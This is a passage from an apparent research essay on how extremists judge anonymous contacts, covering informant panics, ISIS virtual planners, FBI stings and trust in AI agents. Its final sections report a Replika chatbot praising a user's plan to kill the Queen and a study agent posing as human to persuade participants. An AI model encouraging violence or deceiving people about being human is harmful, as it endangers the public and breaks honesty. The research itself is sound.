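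The American far right had a similar panic after the Capitol riot of January 2021. Groups that had cheered the riot turned on each other once arrests began, according to *After the insurrection* (2022), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab. People who called for violence on forums were accused of being part of a government plot, and leaders speculated about which of their rivals were cooperating with investigators. The Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street violence, learned that their leader had been an informant, and chapters began to break away from the national organisation, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Informant Panic Is Ruining Friendships All Over the Far Right*.

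Other accusations were false. Lawfare found no evidence for the claim that the FBI had created the white nationalist group Patriot Front, though at least 1.6 million users saw one radio host's post suggesting it. The Daily Dot reported that members of the pro-Trump forum patriots.win suspected almost anyone who proposed a course of action, and that nobody could say how to identify a federal agent. Under Bayes' rule, an accusation that is as likely to be made against a genuine member as against an informant leaves q unchanged, though it can still wreck a friendship or a chapter.

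A movement does not necessarily become less violent when its members accuse each other of being federal agents. The Daily Beast's *Inside the Alt-Right Meltdown After Failed Capitol Putsch* described white supremacists who made such accusations while turning away from politics and towards terrorism.

Groups that want to grow also have to limit their suspicion. In *Between Suspicion and Selection*, David and Risius compared a white supremacist forum with one for incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships and often blame women for it. Established incels constantly abused newcomers, and some defended this as protection against infiltrators. The abuse also drove away genuine newcomers, which established members could accept because they wanted a refuge more than a movement. Some white supremacists believed that a large share of their forum's users were infiltrators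 or opponents. They still welcomed newcomers who passed an initial screening, because they hoped to win over as many white people as possible.

### Withdrawal and the move to safer activity

In the weeks after the Capitol riot, organisers called off most planned far-right events. Stewart Rhodes, leader of the Oath Keepers militia, warned members of traps and told them to avoid events at state government buildings. Some groups, including the Proud Boys, urged a temporary break from all political activity. DFRLab found that groups remained reluctant to meet in public through the spring of 2021, and that by the summer some movements had reorganised around local causes such as school curricula and Covid-19 restrictions. For many groups, this retreat from risky gatherings to lawful politics was short.

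Jihadists made a comparable retreat online. Torres Soriano found that the danger of detection led them to shun the forums as places to make friends, and that much of their interaction moved into private chats. Rumours of traps also deterred some of the most committed from moving from online activism to meeting anyone in person. Private chats protected users but made the movement harder to find for sympathisers without contacts. Not everyone saw a general withdrawal, though. The Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2012), wrote in the same year that the internet allowed jihadists around the world to find each other quickly.

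Accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society through violence, have not generally left the internet. In early 2021, while other parts of the far right were cancelling events, two new accelerationist coalitions formed on the messaging service Telegram, according to CTEC's *Militant Accelerationism Coalitions*. They belonged to "Terrorgram", a loose community of neo-Nazi channels. ProPublica and the television programme FRONTLINE found in 2024 that Telegram was still the main hub of accelerationist crime. A study published by GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, used 9,470 posts from 19 public accelerationist Telegram groups, dating from November 2021 to May 2025. ProPublica's evidence includes plots that police interrupted, and the people in those plots may have been less careful than average, but there were evidently enough such people to keep the channels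 going.

Suspicion did not reliably keep infiltrators out. *How I Went Undercover to Expose America's Nazis* (Payne and Shephard, 2025) describes how Scott Payne, then an FBI agent, entered an accelerationist group in 2019 after first approaching it online, decades after far-right writers had begun warning each other about federal informants.

### Leaderless resistance and acting alone

The best-known of those writers was Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan paramilitary who later became a neo-Nazi. In a 1983 essay, excerpted in SPLC's *Louis Beam* (2010), he argued that secret armies with a chain of command were "sitting ducks" for infiltration and entrapment. He proposed "leaderless resistance", in which individuals or small cells share an ideology and respond to events without orders. Beam called it "a child of necessity". ADL's *Extremism in America* (1999) describes him as the first important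 proponent of the idea. According to FDD (2010), his essay reached a wider audience through a meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, in October 1992.

Beam wrote before online stings existed, so he was responding to informants who attended meetings in person. Under his approach, nobody gives orders, so nobody can make sure that followers act or stop them from harming the cause.

A later generation of neo-Nazis reached similar conclusions. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, examined the subculture around *Siege*, a neo-Nazi newsletter from the 1980s, after several of its groups had collapsed. Police had arrested members of some groups, the leader of The Base turned out to be an American living in Russia, and the leader of Feuerkrieg Division turned out to be a 13-year-old in Estonia. Some Telegram channels then began telling followers to stop organising online and look for allies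 among people they knew locally. CREST does not show how many people took this advice. A person may also act alone because no group wants him, or because he never looked for one.

Acting alone should make some attacks weaker. A lone attacker has only his own skills and money, and no one like Errai to find him a partner with the knowledge he lacks. Isolation may also prevent attacks altogether, since CREST expects that activists who give up online networks will struggle to find like-minded people. But a lone attacker can still kill many people, as Brenton Tarrant did when he killed 51 at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019.

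It also makes attacks harder to detect. CREST expects activists who read without posting to leave fewer traces for investigators and less evidence for prosecutors. If no organisation claims an attack, police may not recognise it as political. CREST gives the example of the National Socialist Underground, a German neo-Nazi cell that carried out murders and bombings between 2000 and 2011. The Dial's *Inside Germany's Taxpayer Funded Neo-Nazi Networks* (2024) describes how the cell did this even though the German state was paying informants in the far right.

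Whether the public is safer depends on how these effects compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police stop 80 per cent of group plots but only 40 per cent of lone ones. If ten lone plots replaced ten group plots, police would fail to stop six attacks instead of two, so total harm would fall only if each lone attack did less than a third as much harm as a group attack. If half of the would-be lone attackers gave up for want of a partner, police would fail to stop three attacks, and the threshold would rise to two thirds. If instead each member of a broken-up group planned his own attack, there would be more than ten lone plots, and the threshold would fall below a third. None of the studies of forums or channels provides real values for these quantities, so the claim that infiltration merely replaces detectable plots with undetectable ones is no better supported than the claim that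 it makes extremists harmless.

### Stings, account removals and changes of platform

Stings were not the only pressure on these communities. When Hegghammer spoke at Yale, the researcher Christopher Sullivan asked how to tell distrust caused by policing from distrust that comes with any online contact, and suggested a comparison with other kinds of forum. In Hegghammer's earlier study, al-Qaida's Saudi recruiters already avoided recruiting online between 2002 and 2006, which suggests that much of the distrust comes from the medium. But the medium's lack of faces and voices was much the same in 2006 as in 2011, so it can't easily explain why trust fell between those years. Something that changed must have contributed, and policing is a good candidate.

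Policing involves much more than stings, and the fear of informants followed a wave of arrests that relied heavily on suspects' digital traces. By December 2021, prosecutors had charged more than 685 people over the Capitol riot and used evidence from social media in over 85 per cent of the cases, according to DFRLab. In the same months, social media companies removed accounts, which scattered groups across smaller platforms, and hackers published data from far-right sites. Private infiltrators mattered too. After the 2017 Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, antifascists and journalists were among those who infiltrated groups that recruited online, according to SPLC.

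The Terrorgram community shows how hard it is to isolate one cause of a change in extremists' behaviour. In late summer 2024 French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. American prosecutors then charged Terrorgram's leaders, and Telegram announced that it would give the authorities some identifying information about users. Ayad (2024), in *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*, followed one neo-Nazi channel that responded by opening a group on a more private platform. When he wrote, the channel had more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram and almost 1,000 on the new platform. Outsiders could not search for groups there and needed an invitation to join, so the channel gained privacy but reached fewer people. Ayad attributes the move to the arrests and Telegram's new policy, but he dates the start of Terrorgram's decline to late 2022,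 well before either.

Some changes in extremists' behaviour online have little to do with fear of infiltration. Torres Soriano (2026) found that jihadists took up Facebook, YouTube and Twitter only when the general public did, although they adopted Telegram relatively early for its security. Jihadists may therefore have left forums for social media for the same reason as other users. Torres Soriano (2012) reported that the administrators of al-Shumukh, a jihadist forum, closed it to new members after a church bombing in Alexandria because outsiders were posting hostile comments.

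Torres Soriano also mentions that some jihadists drew up checklists for deciding whether a recruiter was really an FBI agent. These checklists are the clearest sign that stings in particular worried jihadists. But stings were far from deterring everyone. The share of American ISIS prosecutions that involved an informant or undercover agent hardly changed between 2015 and 2023, which shows that the FBI could still find people willing to confide in a stranger after years of publicised arrests. It doesn't show how many people stings frightened into silence.

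## When people follow anonymous handlers anyway

The suspects in the FBI's stings confided in someone who worked for the state, but other people have followed genuine handlers they never met. ISIS supporters planned attacks directed by members in Syria, and a group of men in Britain burned a warehouse on instructions from a Telegram account. These cases suggest that distrust doesn't reliably prevent cooperation, but they don't show how many people refused similar offers.

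### The virtual planners of ISIS

A virtual planner is a member of a terrorist group who directs an attacker abroad through messages without meeting them. ISIS came to rely on virtual planners when border security in Turkey and military pressure made it harder to send trained fighters back to the West, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018). The planners used encrypted messaging apps to find recruits, give them technical advice and choose targets.

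The best-known virtual planner was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who went to ISIS territory in 2013 while on bail. He belonged to a group of about a dozen English-speaking ISIS members in Raqqa, Syria, which the FBI called "the Legion". *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) uses court filings and interviews to trace the influence of Hussain and others like him. It counts 38 ISIS-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, of which at least eight (21 per cent) involved contact with a virtual planner. Six more cases, some of which concerned travel to join ISIS, also involved such contact, bringing the total to 14 cases and 19 people in the United States.

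Seven of the plots date from 2015 and 2016, and none killed anyone except attackers. In at least five, an FBI informant or undercover agent was also in touch with the plotter. Hussain laid out a plan for Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, to kidnap and kill a soldier and then attack a police station. An informant discussed the plot with both men, and neither realised he was an informant. In May 2015 two men opened fire outside a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, wounding a security officer before a policeman shot them dead. At least one of them had been exchanging messages with an undercover FBI agent, who had urged him to "tear up Texas" some days before the attack. The government argued that this was not incitement.

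The planners had more experience of secrecy than their recruits, but they misjudged people too. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, another ISIS planner, had arranged for $700 to reach Mohamed Jalloh, a former national guardsman in Virginia. In 2016 he introduced Jalloh to a contact in the United States so that the two could plan an attack, not knowing that the contact was an FBI informant. Jalloh had more reason than most to trust this stranger, because a real member of ISIS had recommended him. But al-Sudani was thousands of kilometres away and could judge the informant only from messages, so his recommendation was little evidence that the man could be trusted.

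Planners were more successful in Europe. Petter Nesser and two colleagues counted 38 well-documented plots there with some link to ISIS between 2014 and November 2016, and 19 of them involved instruction over the internet. Rachid Kassim, who ran a French-language Telegram channel, was probably behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016, according to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens. If so, people in at least nine plots followed his messages that year. Investigators also linked him to at least two cases that had at first looked like the work of people acting alone.

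Few of these plots caused deaths. Two teenagers cut the throat of an 85-year-old priest in northern France, and a man whom investigators suspected of having an online planner killed two people at a policeman's home near Paris. In the same period, attackers whom ISIS had trained and sent killed far more people. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by foreign fighters. But the number of recruits who agreed to take part is a better measure of distrust than the number who succeeded, because a recruit who builds a bad bomb or talks about his plans on Twitter has still agreed to work for someone he doesn't know.

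Recruits kept agreeing to work with online handlers after American airstrikes killed Hussain and al-Sudani. Krause (2025), in *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province*, identified seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 in which suspects had contact with the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Members in Afghanistan, and intermediaries in countries such as Turkey and Iran, advised them over Telegram on targets, weapons and logistics. None of the seven attacks took place. Krause left out cases in which officials alleged a link that prosecutors later struggled to prove, such as the 2024 plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna. Across all jihadist groups, European authorities foiled 73 plots between January 2022 and March 2025. According to open sources, suspects in about 20 of these, a little over a quarter, had been in contact with an online recruiter, though such sources may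 miss contacts that the authorities kept secret.

### Why a known organisation's name helps

Many recruits sought out a planner themselves. Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, found al-Sudani's contact details in an ISIS document online and wrote to him in December 2015. Jihadists tended to trust official publications, so being listed in one made al-Sudani more credible. Hussain was a celebrity among English-speaking ISIS supporters, and some asked him for permission to carry out attacks they had already thought of. Munther Omar Saleh, in New York, asked on behalf of a friend whether it was permissible to die while attacking a police car, and Hussain said it was.

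Getting the address from the organisation itself probably lowers q, the chance that the contact is false, but the organisation's name alone does not. While Lutchman was writing to al-Sudani, he planned a New Year's Eve attack with three men he took for fellow supporters, who were all working for the FBI. They also paid for a machete and other items, which cost $40 he didn't have. In the same month, he confided in both al-Sudani, a genuine member of ISIS, and the three false supporters.

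Shared language and background may also have helped. The suspects in the seven plots Krause describes came overwhelmingly from Central Asian and North Caucasian communities, and he attributes the group's success in making contacts to the unusually large amount of propaganda it produced in many languages. People may trust someone who writes in their own language about familiar grievances. But the planners may simply have reached more people in these communities, and we can't tell from the suspects' origins alone which explanation is right.

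### People who do it for money

ISIS seldom paid its American followers much. Mohamed Elshinawy, of Baltimore, was the only person in the United States known to have received thousands of dollars from the group for an attack, according to HSToday's summary of research by Seamus Hughes. A prosecutor said he was on salary. Jalloh's $700 was more typical, and most planners offered only advice and encouragement.

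Money matters much more in the sabotage that European governments attribute to Russia. In March 2024 a fire damaged an east London warehouse that a company used to send supplies to Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in his early twenties, had organised it for a Telegram account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain has banned as a terrorist group. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Earl knew which side he was working for, but the men who lit the fire may have known much less, and prosecutors charged them with arson but not with working for a foreign power.

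A paid recruit has less need than an ideological one to know who the handler is. An extremist wants to be sure that the handler shares the cause, whereas someone who burns a building for a fee mainly wants to be sure of being paid. Criminals are also used to clients who don't give their names. A recruit who sees the job as ordinary arson will expect an ordinary sentence, and may not expect counter-terrorism detectives to investigate. He therefore sets L too low in the decision rule, even if his estimate of q is reasonable.

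Earl and the others had a real client, and the police caught them by investigating after the fire. Fear of informants would have been a poor way to judge their risk. The client was abroad and lost little when the police arrested people he had hired for a single job, so even frequent arrests may not deter the government behind him from recruiting this way.

Israeli authorities have described similar recruitment by Iran, often beginning with very small tasks. In October 2024, the police and the Shin Bet security service alleged that a man from Ramat Gan had sprayed graffiti for an online contact, later set cars on fire, and finally agreed to kill someone. Each task can look only slightly worse than the last, so the recruit may never weigh the whole risk. Being paid for the graffiti also makes the contact seem reliable, though it shows only that he pays. This sequence comes from the authorities'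 account of someone they arrested, so we can't tell from it how many people did the first task and then stopped replying.

### The Sturdivant case

Christian Sturdivant, from Mint Hill, North Carolina, allegedly trusted two unknown contacts almost four years apart. He was 18 when the FBI arrested him on 31 December 2025, so he was 14 or 15 at the time of the first contact.

FBI agent James Barnacle told a press conference that in January 2022 Sturdivant was in touch through social media with an unidentified ISIS member overseas. The contact allegedly told him to dress in black, knock on people's doors and attack them with a hammer. According to JNS's *North Carolina man arrested for alleged ISIS-inspired terror attack*, Barnacle said that Sturdivant did dress in black and left home with a hammer before his family intervened. Good Morning America reported a slightly different account from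 court records, in which he planned to attack a neighbour with a hammer and a knife, and his grandfather restrained him when he was almost out of the door.

If the allegations are true, Sturdivant was a boy when he armed himself to attack people on the word of someone he knew only from the internet. The authorities have not said who the contact was or how they know that he belonged to ISIS. The contact may have been a member, or a supporter who claimed to be one. Sturdivant could not have known which, so the answer matters little for judging how careful he was.

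Prosecutors did not charge him in 2022. He received psychiatric care and his grandfather locked away the knives in the house, according to IBTimes UK's *'18-Year-Old Preparing for Jihad'*. The FBI believed he no longer had access to social media. But by early December 2025 he was posting support for ISIS on TikTok, under a name that meant roughly "Abu Bakr the American".

According to the Justice Department's *FBI Disrupts Alleged New Year's Eve Attack* (2026), Sturdivant began writing on 12 December to an online covert employee whom he took for a member of ISIS. Carolina Journal's *NYE ISIS terror attack thwarted in North Carolina* reported that US attorney Russ Ferguson said the employee worked for the New York City police. Sturdivant allegedly told this contact that he would "do jihad soon", and on 14 December sent a picture of two hammers and a knife. He later named a particular grocery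 store as his target. On 19 December, he sent a recording of himself swearing loyalty to ISIS.

The FBI's office in Charlotte learned of Sturdivant's posts on 18 December and watched him around the clock over Christmas. On 26 December he wrote that he would use a flag to make sure people attributed the attack to ISIS, and the next day that he was "preparing for martyrdom", according to KIRO 7's *18-year-old charged with planning ISIS attack at North Carolina grocery store*. Agents searched his home on 29 December. They reported finding two hammers and two butcher's knives under his bed, tactical gloves, a vest, and handwritten plans to stab up to 20 or 21 people at the store and a Burger King and then attack the police who responded. Sturdivant worked at a Burger King. Agents arrested him as he left a medical facility.

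A grand jury indicted him in January 2026 for attempting to provide material support to ISIS, a charge that carries up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Federal Indictment Charges Man With Attempting To Provide Material Support To ISIS* (2026) describes the charges as allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

Based on the public account, the officer probably did not give Sturdivant the idea. Ferguson said that Sturdivant had been planning the attack for about a year, and the 2022 episode came before that. But the Justice Department quotes almost nothing that the officer wrote, so it is hard to tell how much the officer encouraged him. IBTimes UK mentions critics who regard such stings as entrapment of vulnerable people.

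The first episode ended with his family stopping him and doctors treating him. It may not have taught him anything about false contacts, since nobody has suggested that the contact in 2022 worked for the police. He also seems to have needed very little from the second contact. In the published messages he announces his plans, swears an oath and makes sure that ISIS will get the credit, but he doesn't ask for a weapon or for help. He seems to have mainly wanted the group to recognise him as one of its own.

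If he really intended to die, the threat of prison would also have mattered little to him. The remaining risk of trusting a false contact was that someone would stop the attack. That should still have made him cautious, because telling a stranger when and where the attack would happen lost him the chance to carry it out. Either he was almost certain the contact was genuine, or he didn't consider whether the contact might be false. The published messages support both readings.

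### Youth, loneliness and illness

Other young defendants have similarly confided in informants and undercover officers. Sheikhdoon Mohamud, an 18-year-old in Minnesota, allegedly exchanged hundreds of messages with an FBI informant from about December 2024, when he was 16 or 17. Agents arrested him in October 2026 over an alleged plan to attack the Mall of America, according to a Justice Department announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* (2026). Two others have pleaded guilty. Michael Teekaye, 22, told an undercover officer about his plan to join ISIS and received 15 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Attempting to Provide Material Support to ISIS* (2026). Muhammad Shahzeb Khan, 21, planned a mass shooting at a Jewish centre in Brooklyn with two people who were both undercover officers.

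Khan reversed the usual roles. He chose the target and, according to News India Times' *Pakistani National Pleads Guilty To Attempting To Commit ISIS-Inspired Attack* (2026), repeatedly told the officers to obtain rifles and ammunition. A person giving orders can be as careless as one receiving them, perhaps because he sees the others as his recruits rather than as strangers who might be testing him.

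European evidence suggests that young people are not especially likely to follow online handlers. Of the jihadist plots foiled there between January 2022 and March 2025, 13 per cent of those involving minors included contact with an online recruiter (about 4 of 30), compared with 37 per cent of those involving only adults (about 16 of 43), though these numbers are small. Much of the propaganda that reaches teenagers comes from other teenagers rather than ISIS members, and planners may prefer adults because they expect minors to be unreliable.

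But minors were less careful in other ways. Police traced 70 per cent of the plots involving them through what they had posted or discussed openly online, compared with 42 per cent of the adults' plots. All but one of the 31 plots and attacks involving minors failed. A teenager who shares his views openly is easy for an undercover officer to find, whether or not he is easier to recruit. This could explain why so many young people appear in American stings while relatively few in Europe had a genuine handler.

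Loneliness has somewhat better support as a factor. *Online radicalisation* (Whittaker, 2022) studied 201 ISIS terrorists in the United States between 2012 and 2018. Only 17 first entered extremist circles through the internet, and all 17 were looking for something missing from their face-to-face relationships. Five may have radicalised entirely online, and several of those five were socially isolated. An isolated person may value the conversation itself highly, even if nothing comes of the plan, which raises B in the decision rule. They also have fewer people around who might tell them that a new friend seems suspicious.

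Justin Sullivan, an 18-year-old in North Carolina, was shy and spent most of his time alone in his room. In 2015 he was in touch with both Hussain and an undercover FBI employee, and asked the employee to kill his parents. He seems never to have met the employee in person. But such isolation was unusual, since at least 167 of Whittaker's 201 terrorists were also active offline. Most people in Whittaker's study knew other extremists in person, so a lack of company can't explain their willingness to talk to strangers.

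The evidence on mental illness is also mixed. Lutchman had a mental illness, had reportedly stopped taking his medication and had tried to kill himself several times. His history and Sturdivant's psychiatric treatment suggest that mental illness can impair people's judgement of a contact, though neither case shows that it did. Open sources report a psychological condition for only two suspects, both adults, in the European plots foiled between 2022 and early 2025, though reporters may not have known about others. Mental illness may be conspicuous in American stings partly because defence lawyers raise it in court and critics of stings write about the defendants who have it.

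### What arrests cannot show about caution

Court records leave out people who suspected a trap, lost interest or never answered, so the FBI's many successful stings don't show whether trust or suspicion is more common.

Arrests are weak evidence of how readily people confide in undercover officers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of those who confide eventually face charges. Twenty prosecutions could then come from 80 approaches in which half of the people confided, or from 4,000 in which 1 per cent did. Prosecutions can also stay level while people grow more cautious. If officers doubled their approaches from 400 to 800 while the share of people who confided fell from 10 to 5 per cent, there would be 20 prosecutions in both periods.

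Officers also don't approach extremists at random. Abdulkader, Lutchman, Sullivan and Sturdivant all drew attention to themselves before or during the investigation, mostly by posting about ISIS. Someone who praises beheadings on a monitored platform like Twitter has already shown less caution than someone who reads the same material without posting. Even if the FBI published how often people refuse its approaches, the figure would probably make extremists in general look more trusting than they are.

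The opposite error can also occur. A person who follows a genuine handler may be counted as a lone attacker if he dies in the attack or the police never identify him, as initially happened in the cases linked to Kassim. ASIS International reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, most of them by people acting alone or in small groups that had formed on their own. Some of these people may have turned down a handler because they distrusted him. Others may never have received an offer, and a few may have had a handler whom nobody discovered.

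Refusals come to light only by accident. In 2014 Hussain and another member of the Legion, Reyaad Khan, asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota to carry out an attack in the United States, and he refused. Researchers know this because a court later convicted him of lying to investigators about the contact. If he had told the truth, or if the FBI had never questioned him, his refusal would probably have stayed unknown. His reason is unclear. He may have suspected a trap, or he may have been willing to argue about ISIS online but not to kill anyone.

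Whittaker lists the lack of comparable base rates as a limitation of his study. To find out how common caution is, researchers would need a record of every approach, including the ones that led nowhere. Security services probably hold part of that record, since FBI employees could claim credit for their posts and personas. A useful record would also show whether each person ignored the message, broke off the conversation, accused the officer of being a spy or went on to discuss a crime. The messages would help researchers distinguish people who feared a trap from people who didn't want to take part in violence.

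Phones and online accounts seized from genuine planners would provide a comparison, as the backups of the Ansar al-Mujahideen forum did for its administrators. If people refused real planners and undercover officers equally often, that would suggest they could not distinguish between the two and were cautious towards strangers in general. Interviews with former extremists could add their reasons, though people may misremember why they turned down an offer ten years ago. The dates of refusals would be especially valuable. A rise in refusals soon after a widely reported sting, in places where officers had not changed whom they approached or how, would be fairly direct evidence that publicity about stings makes extremists more cautious.

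## Whether extremists would trust an anonymous AI agent

Researchers know little about how often extremists refuse human strangers, and even less about how they would treat an anonymous AI agent. There seems to be no public case of an extremist accepting or refusing help from such an agent. Indirect evidence comes from extremists who already use chatbots, from a would-be assassin who confided in one, and from experiments on ordinary people. Most of it concerns AI systems that people chose to use or took for humans, so it is only a rough guide to how extremists would treat an anonymous agent.

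### Chatbots, local models and unknown agents

Someone who opens a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT knows which company runs it. The company isn't posing as a fellow extremist, and the user doesn't expect it to share the cause. The user does risk surveillance, much as they would when using a phone, because the company keeps a log of the conversation and may review it or have to give it to the police.

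A local model removes most of that risk, although police who seize the user's machine may still find the conversation there. The user mainly has to worry about whether the answers are right.

An unknown agent that contacts extremists or offers them help is a complete stranger to them. It may be a rogue system, or a security service or a fraudster may be running it.

| | Who usually starts the contact | Who else may see the conversation | What the person mainly has to trust |
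|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | The user | The company, and the police if they obtain its logs | That the company will not report the conversation |
| Local model | The user | Nobody, unless someone gains access to the machine | That the answers are correct |
| Unknown agent | The agent, or a user answering its offer | Whoever runs it | That whoever runs it is not an enemy |

People can therefore trust an AI system to be competent without trusting the people who run it, as criminals who use chatbots already do. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of "romance-baiting" operations in Southeast Asia, which win victims' affection over weeks of messages and then steer them into fake investments. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT every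 day. Their bosses strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. The scammers kept using chatbots but chose one whose operator worried them less.

Jihadists have similar worries. In April 2025 the Qiman Electronic Foundation, an ISIS media outlet, published a guide to AI tools and their dangers in English and Arabic. BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes the outlet's deep concern about privacy and the data that such tools collect. The guide shows that the outlet thought its readers were using chatbots or were about to, but not whether they took the advice.

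### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews in 2025 and 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). They told her fighters had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*.

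Some of them had faith in the technology. "We believe it knows everything," one told Juelich, as quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Another contrasted AI's accuracy with trial and error, which "can kill you", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Both men were talking about whether the answers were right, and nobody in the published accounts describes wondering whether a chatbot could be used against them.

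The fighters also had little reason to wonder about AI, because people they trusted had introduced them to it. Former commanders said that foreign ISIS fighters brought AI to ISWAP from about 2023, along with laptops, encryption software and paid subscriptions. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP militant recalled that the trainers gathered senior members and demonstrated a chatbot on a big screen. Both factions then set up special AI units that answered other fighters' questions, so an ordinary fighter could get a chatbot's advice through a comrade. Al-Qaida's recruiters in Saudi Arabia similarly relied on personal connections, and an unknown agent would have nobody to vouch for it.

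Fighters in the Nigerian bush also risk less by using a commercial chatbot than a plotter in Ohio does. The Nigerian army already wants to capture or kill them, so a company's log adds little to their danger. A log could lead police to investigate a plotter they had never heard of.

Juelich's evidence has serious limits. Premium Times reviewed the 93-page study and found that many of its central claims relied on defectors' accounts and could not be independently verified. The study contains no platform records or forensic evidence. Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims and can't tell whether AI made the group more effective or former members only thought it did. This is less of a problem for the question of trust, which concerns what members believed about the chatbots. But defectors may still exaggerate how advanced the group was.

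### The Chail case

Jaswant Singh Chail's case is closer to that of the isolated young people who confided in undercover officers. Chail, a young man in Britain with a mental illness, used the app Replika to create an AI companion called Sarai. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts their conversations from the court's sentencing. In December 2021 Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, and the chatbot replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." It later assured him that he would be able to do it. The LADbible journalist Nair reported that Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle that year to kill Elizabeth II, and that a court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

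Chail told Sarai, a chatbot he had created on an app, about a planned killing. Few people would tell a stranger this, but he had talked to Sarai at length before he mentioned the plan. He also knew that he was using an app, and may not have thought of the conversation as telling anyone at all. The conversation was later used in a criminal court, which shows that chats with a commercial chatbot can become evidence even when nobody working for the police took part in them.

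He also seems to have wanted approval more than practical help. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user can give approval even if nobody meant it to recruit. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) is an interview study of specialists who deal with abuse on online platforms. One specialist knew of several cases in which bots that nobody had built to radicalise people supported users who announced an attack, as if telling them to follow their dreams. Other participants worried that extremists would build bots with invented personalities to form relationships and recruit.

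Jonathan Hall, who reviews the United Kingdom's terrorism laws, was more sceptical in 2025. He knew of only one person, Chail, who had planned an attack in conversation with a chatbot, and said the lack of other cases could mean the issue was "overblown". Juelich's interviews weaken that argument as it applies to organised groups. Neither those interviews nor a single specialist's recollection shows that many lone attackers confide in chatbots.

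### Experiments with AI partners

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment, much longer than most, that directly tested whether people trust an AI partner more or less than a human one. They asked 32 people, 22 of whom completed the study, to text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They told participants only that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person from the first author's university who had received six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built mainly on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added software that delayed its replies, inserted small typing errors and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both followed plans taken from scammers' playbooks.

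On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of participants and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent, or about ten people against four. Participants also rated the AI agent higher on emotional trust and overall trust. If AI and human partners were equally good at winning trust, a difference in overall trust this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The agent's lead in reliability, the kind of trust that a conspirator needs most, was weaker and could more easily have been chance. Participants sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the AI agent, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

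The result is striking, but the two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were also probably less skilled than the real scammers they stood in for, who have months of practice. Most importantly, the agent pretended to be human and had instructions to deny being an AI. The study therefore measures how well an AI system can win trust while posing as a human. This matters for AI personas, but it provides little evidence about trust in an agent that admits to being a machine.

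*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cooperate differently depending on whether they think their partner is a human or a machine. Thirty people each played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player scores more by betraying the other, but both score more if they both cooperate than if neither does. The researchers told participants that they were playing 50 rounds against a human, 50 against a simple rule-based program and 50 against a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. In fact, they played every round against GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the measures of cooperation differed significantly depending on what participants had been told, so people were responding to who they thought their partner was as well as to what it did.

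Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with human or computer partners, and told some participants the truth about their partner and others a lie. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), the bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots. The review adds that people may expect a machine to cooperate with them but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. If the same holds for extremists, an agent would lose some of its persuasive power by saying it is an AI.

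None of these participants had anything serious to lose. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a player who cooperated with a partner who didn't scored only one point less than by refusing. In the week-long study, the worst outcome was an unwanted app, and the participants had met their partners through a university. When L is close to zero, the limit in the decision rule is close to 100 per cent, so it makes sense to cooperate with almost anyone. The decision is different for a person whose L is 9 or 99. An effect found in people who risk little may disappear when a mistake could lead to many years in prison.

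But the difference in stakes affects only people who think about the stakes. Sturdivant and Lutchman allegedly told strangers about planned killings with little sign of weighing the consequences. The experiments may predict such people's behavior quite well, but they are a poor guide to the forum members who broke off contact after a wave of arrests.

### What an unknown agent adds

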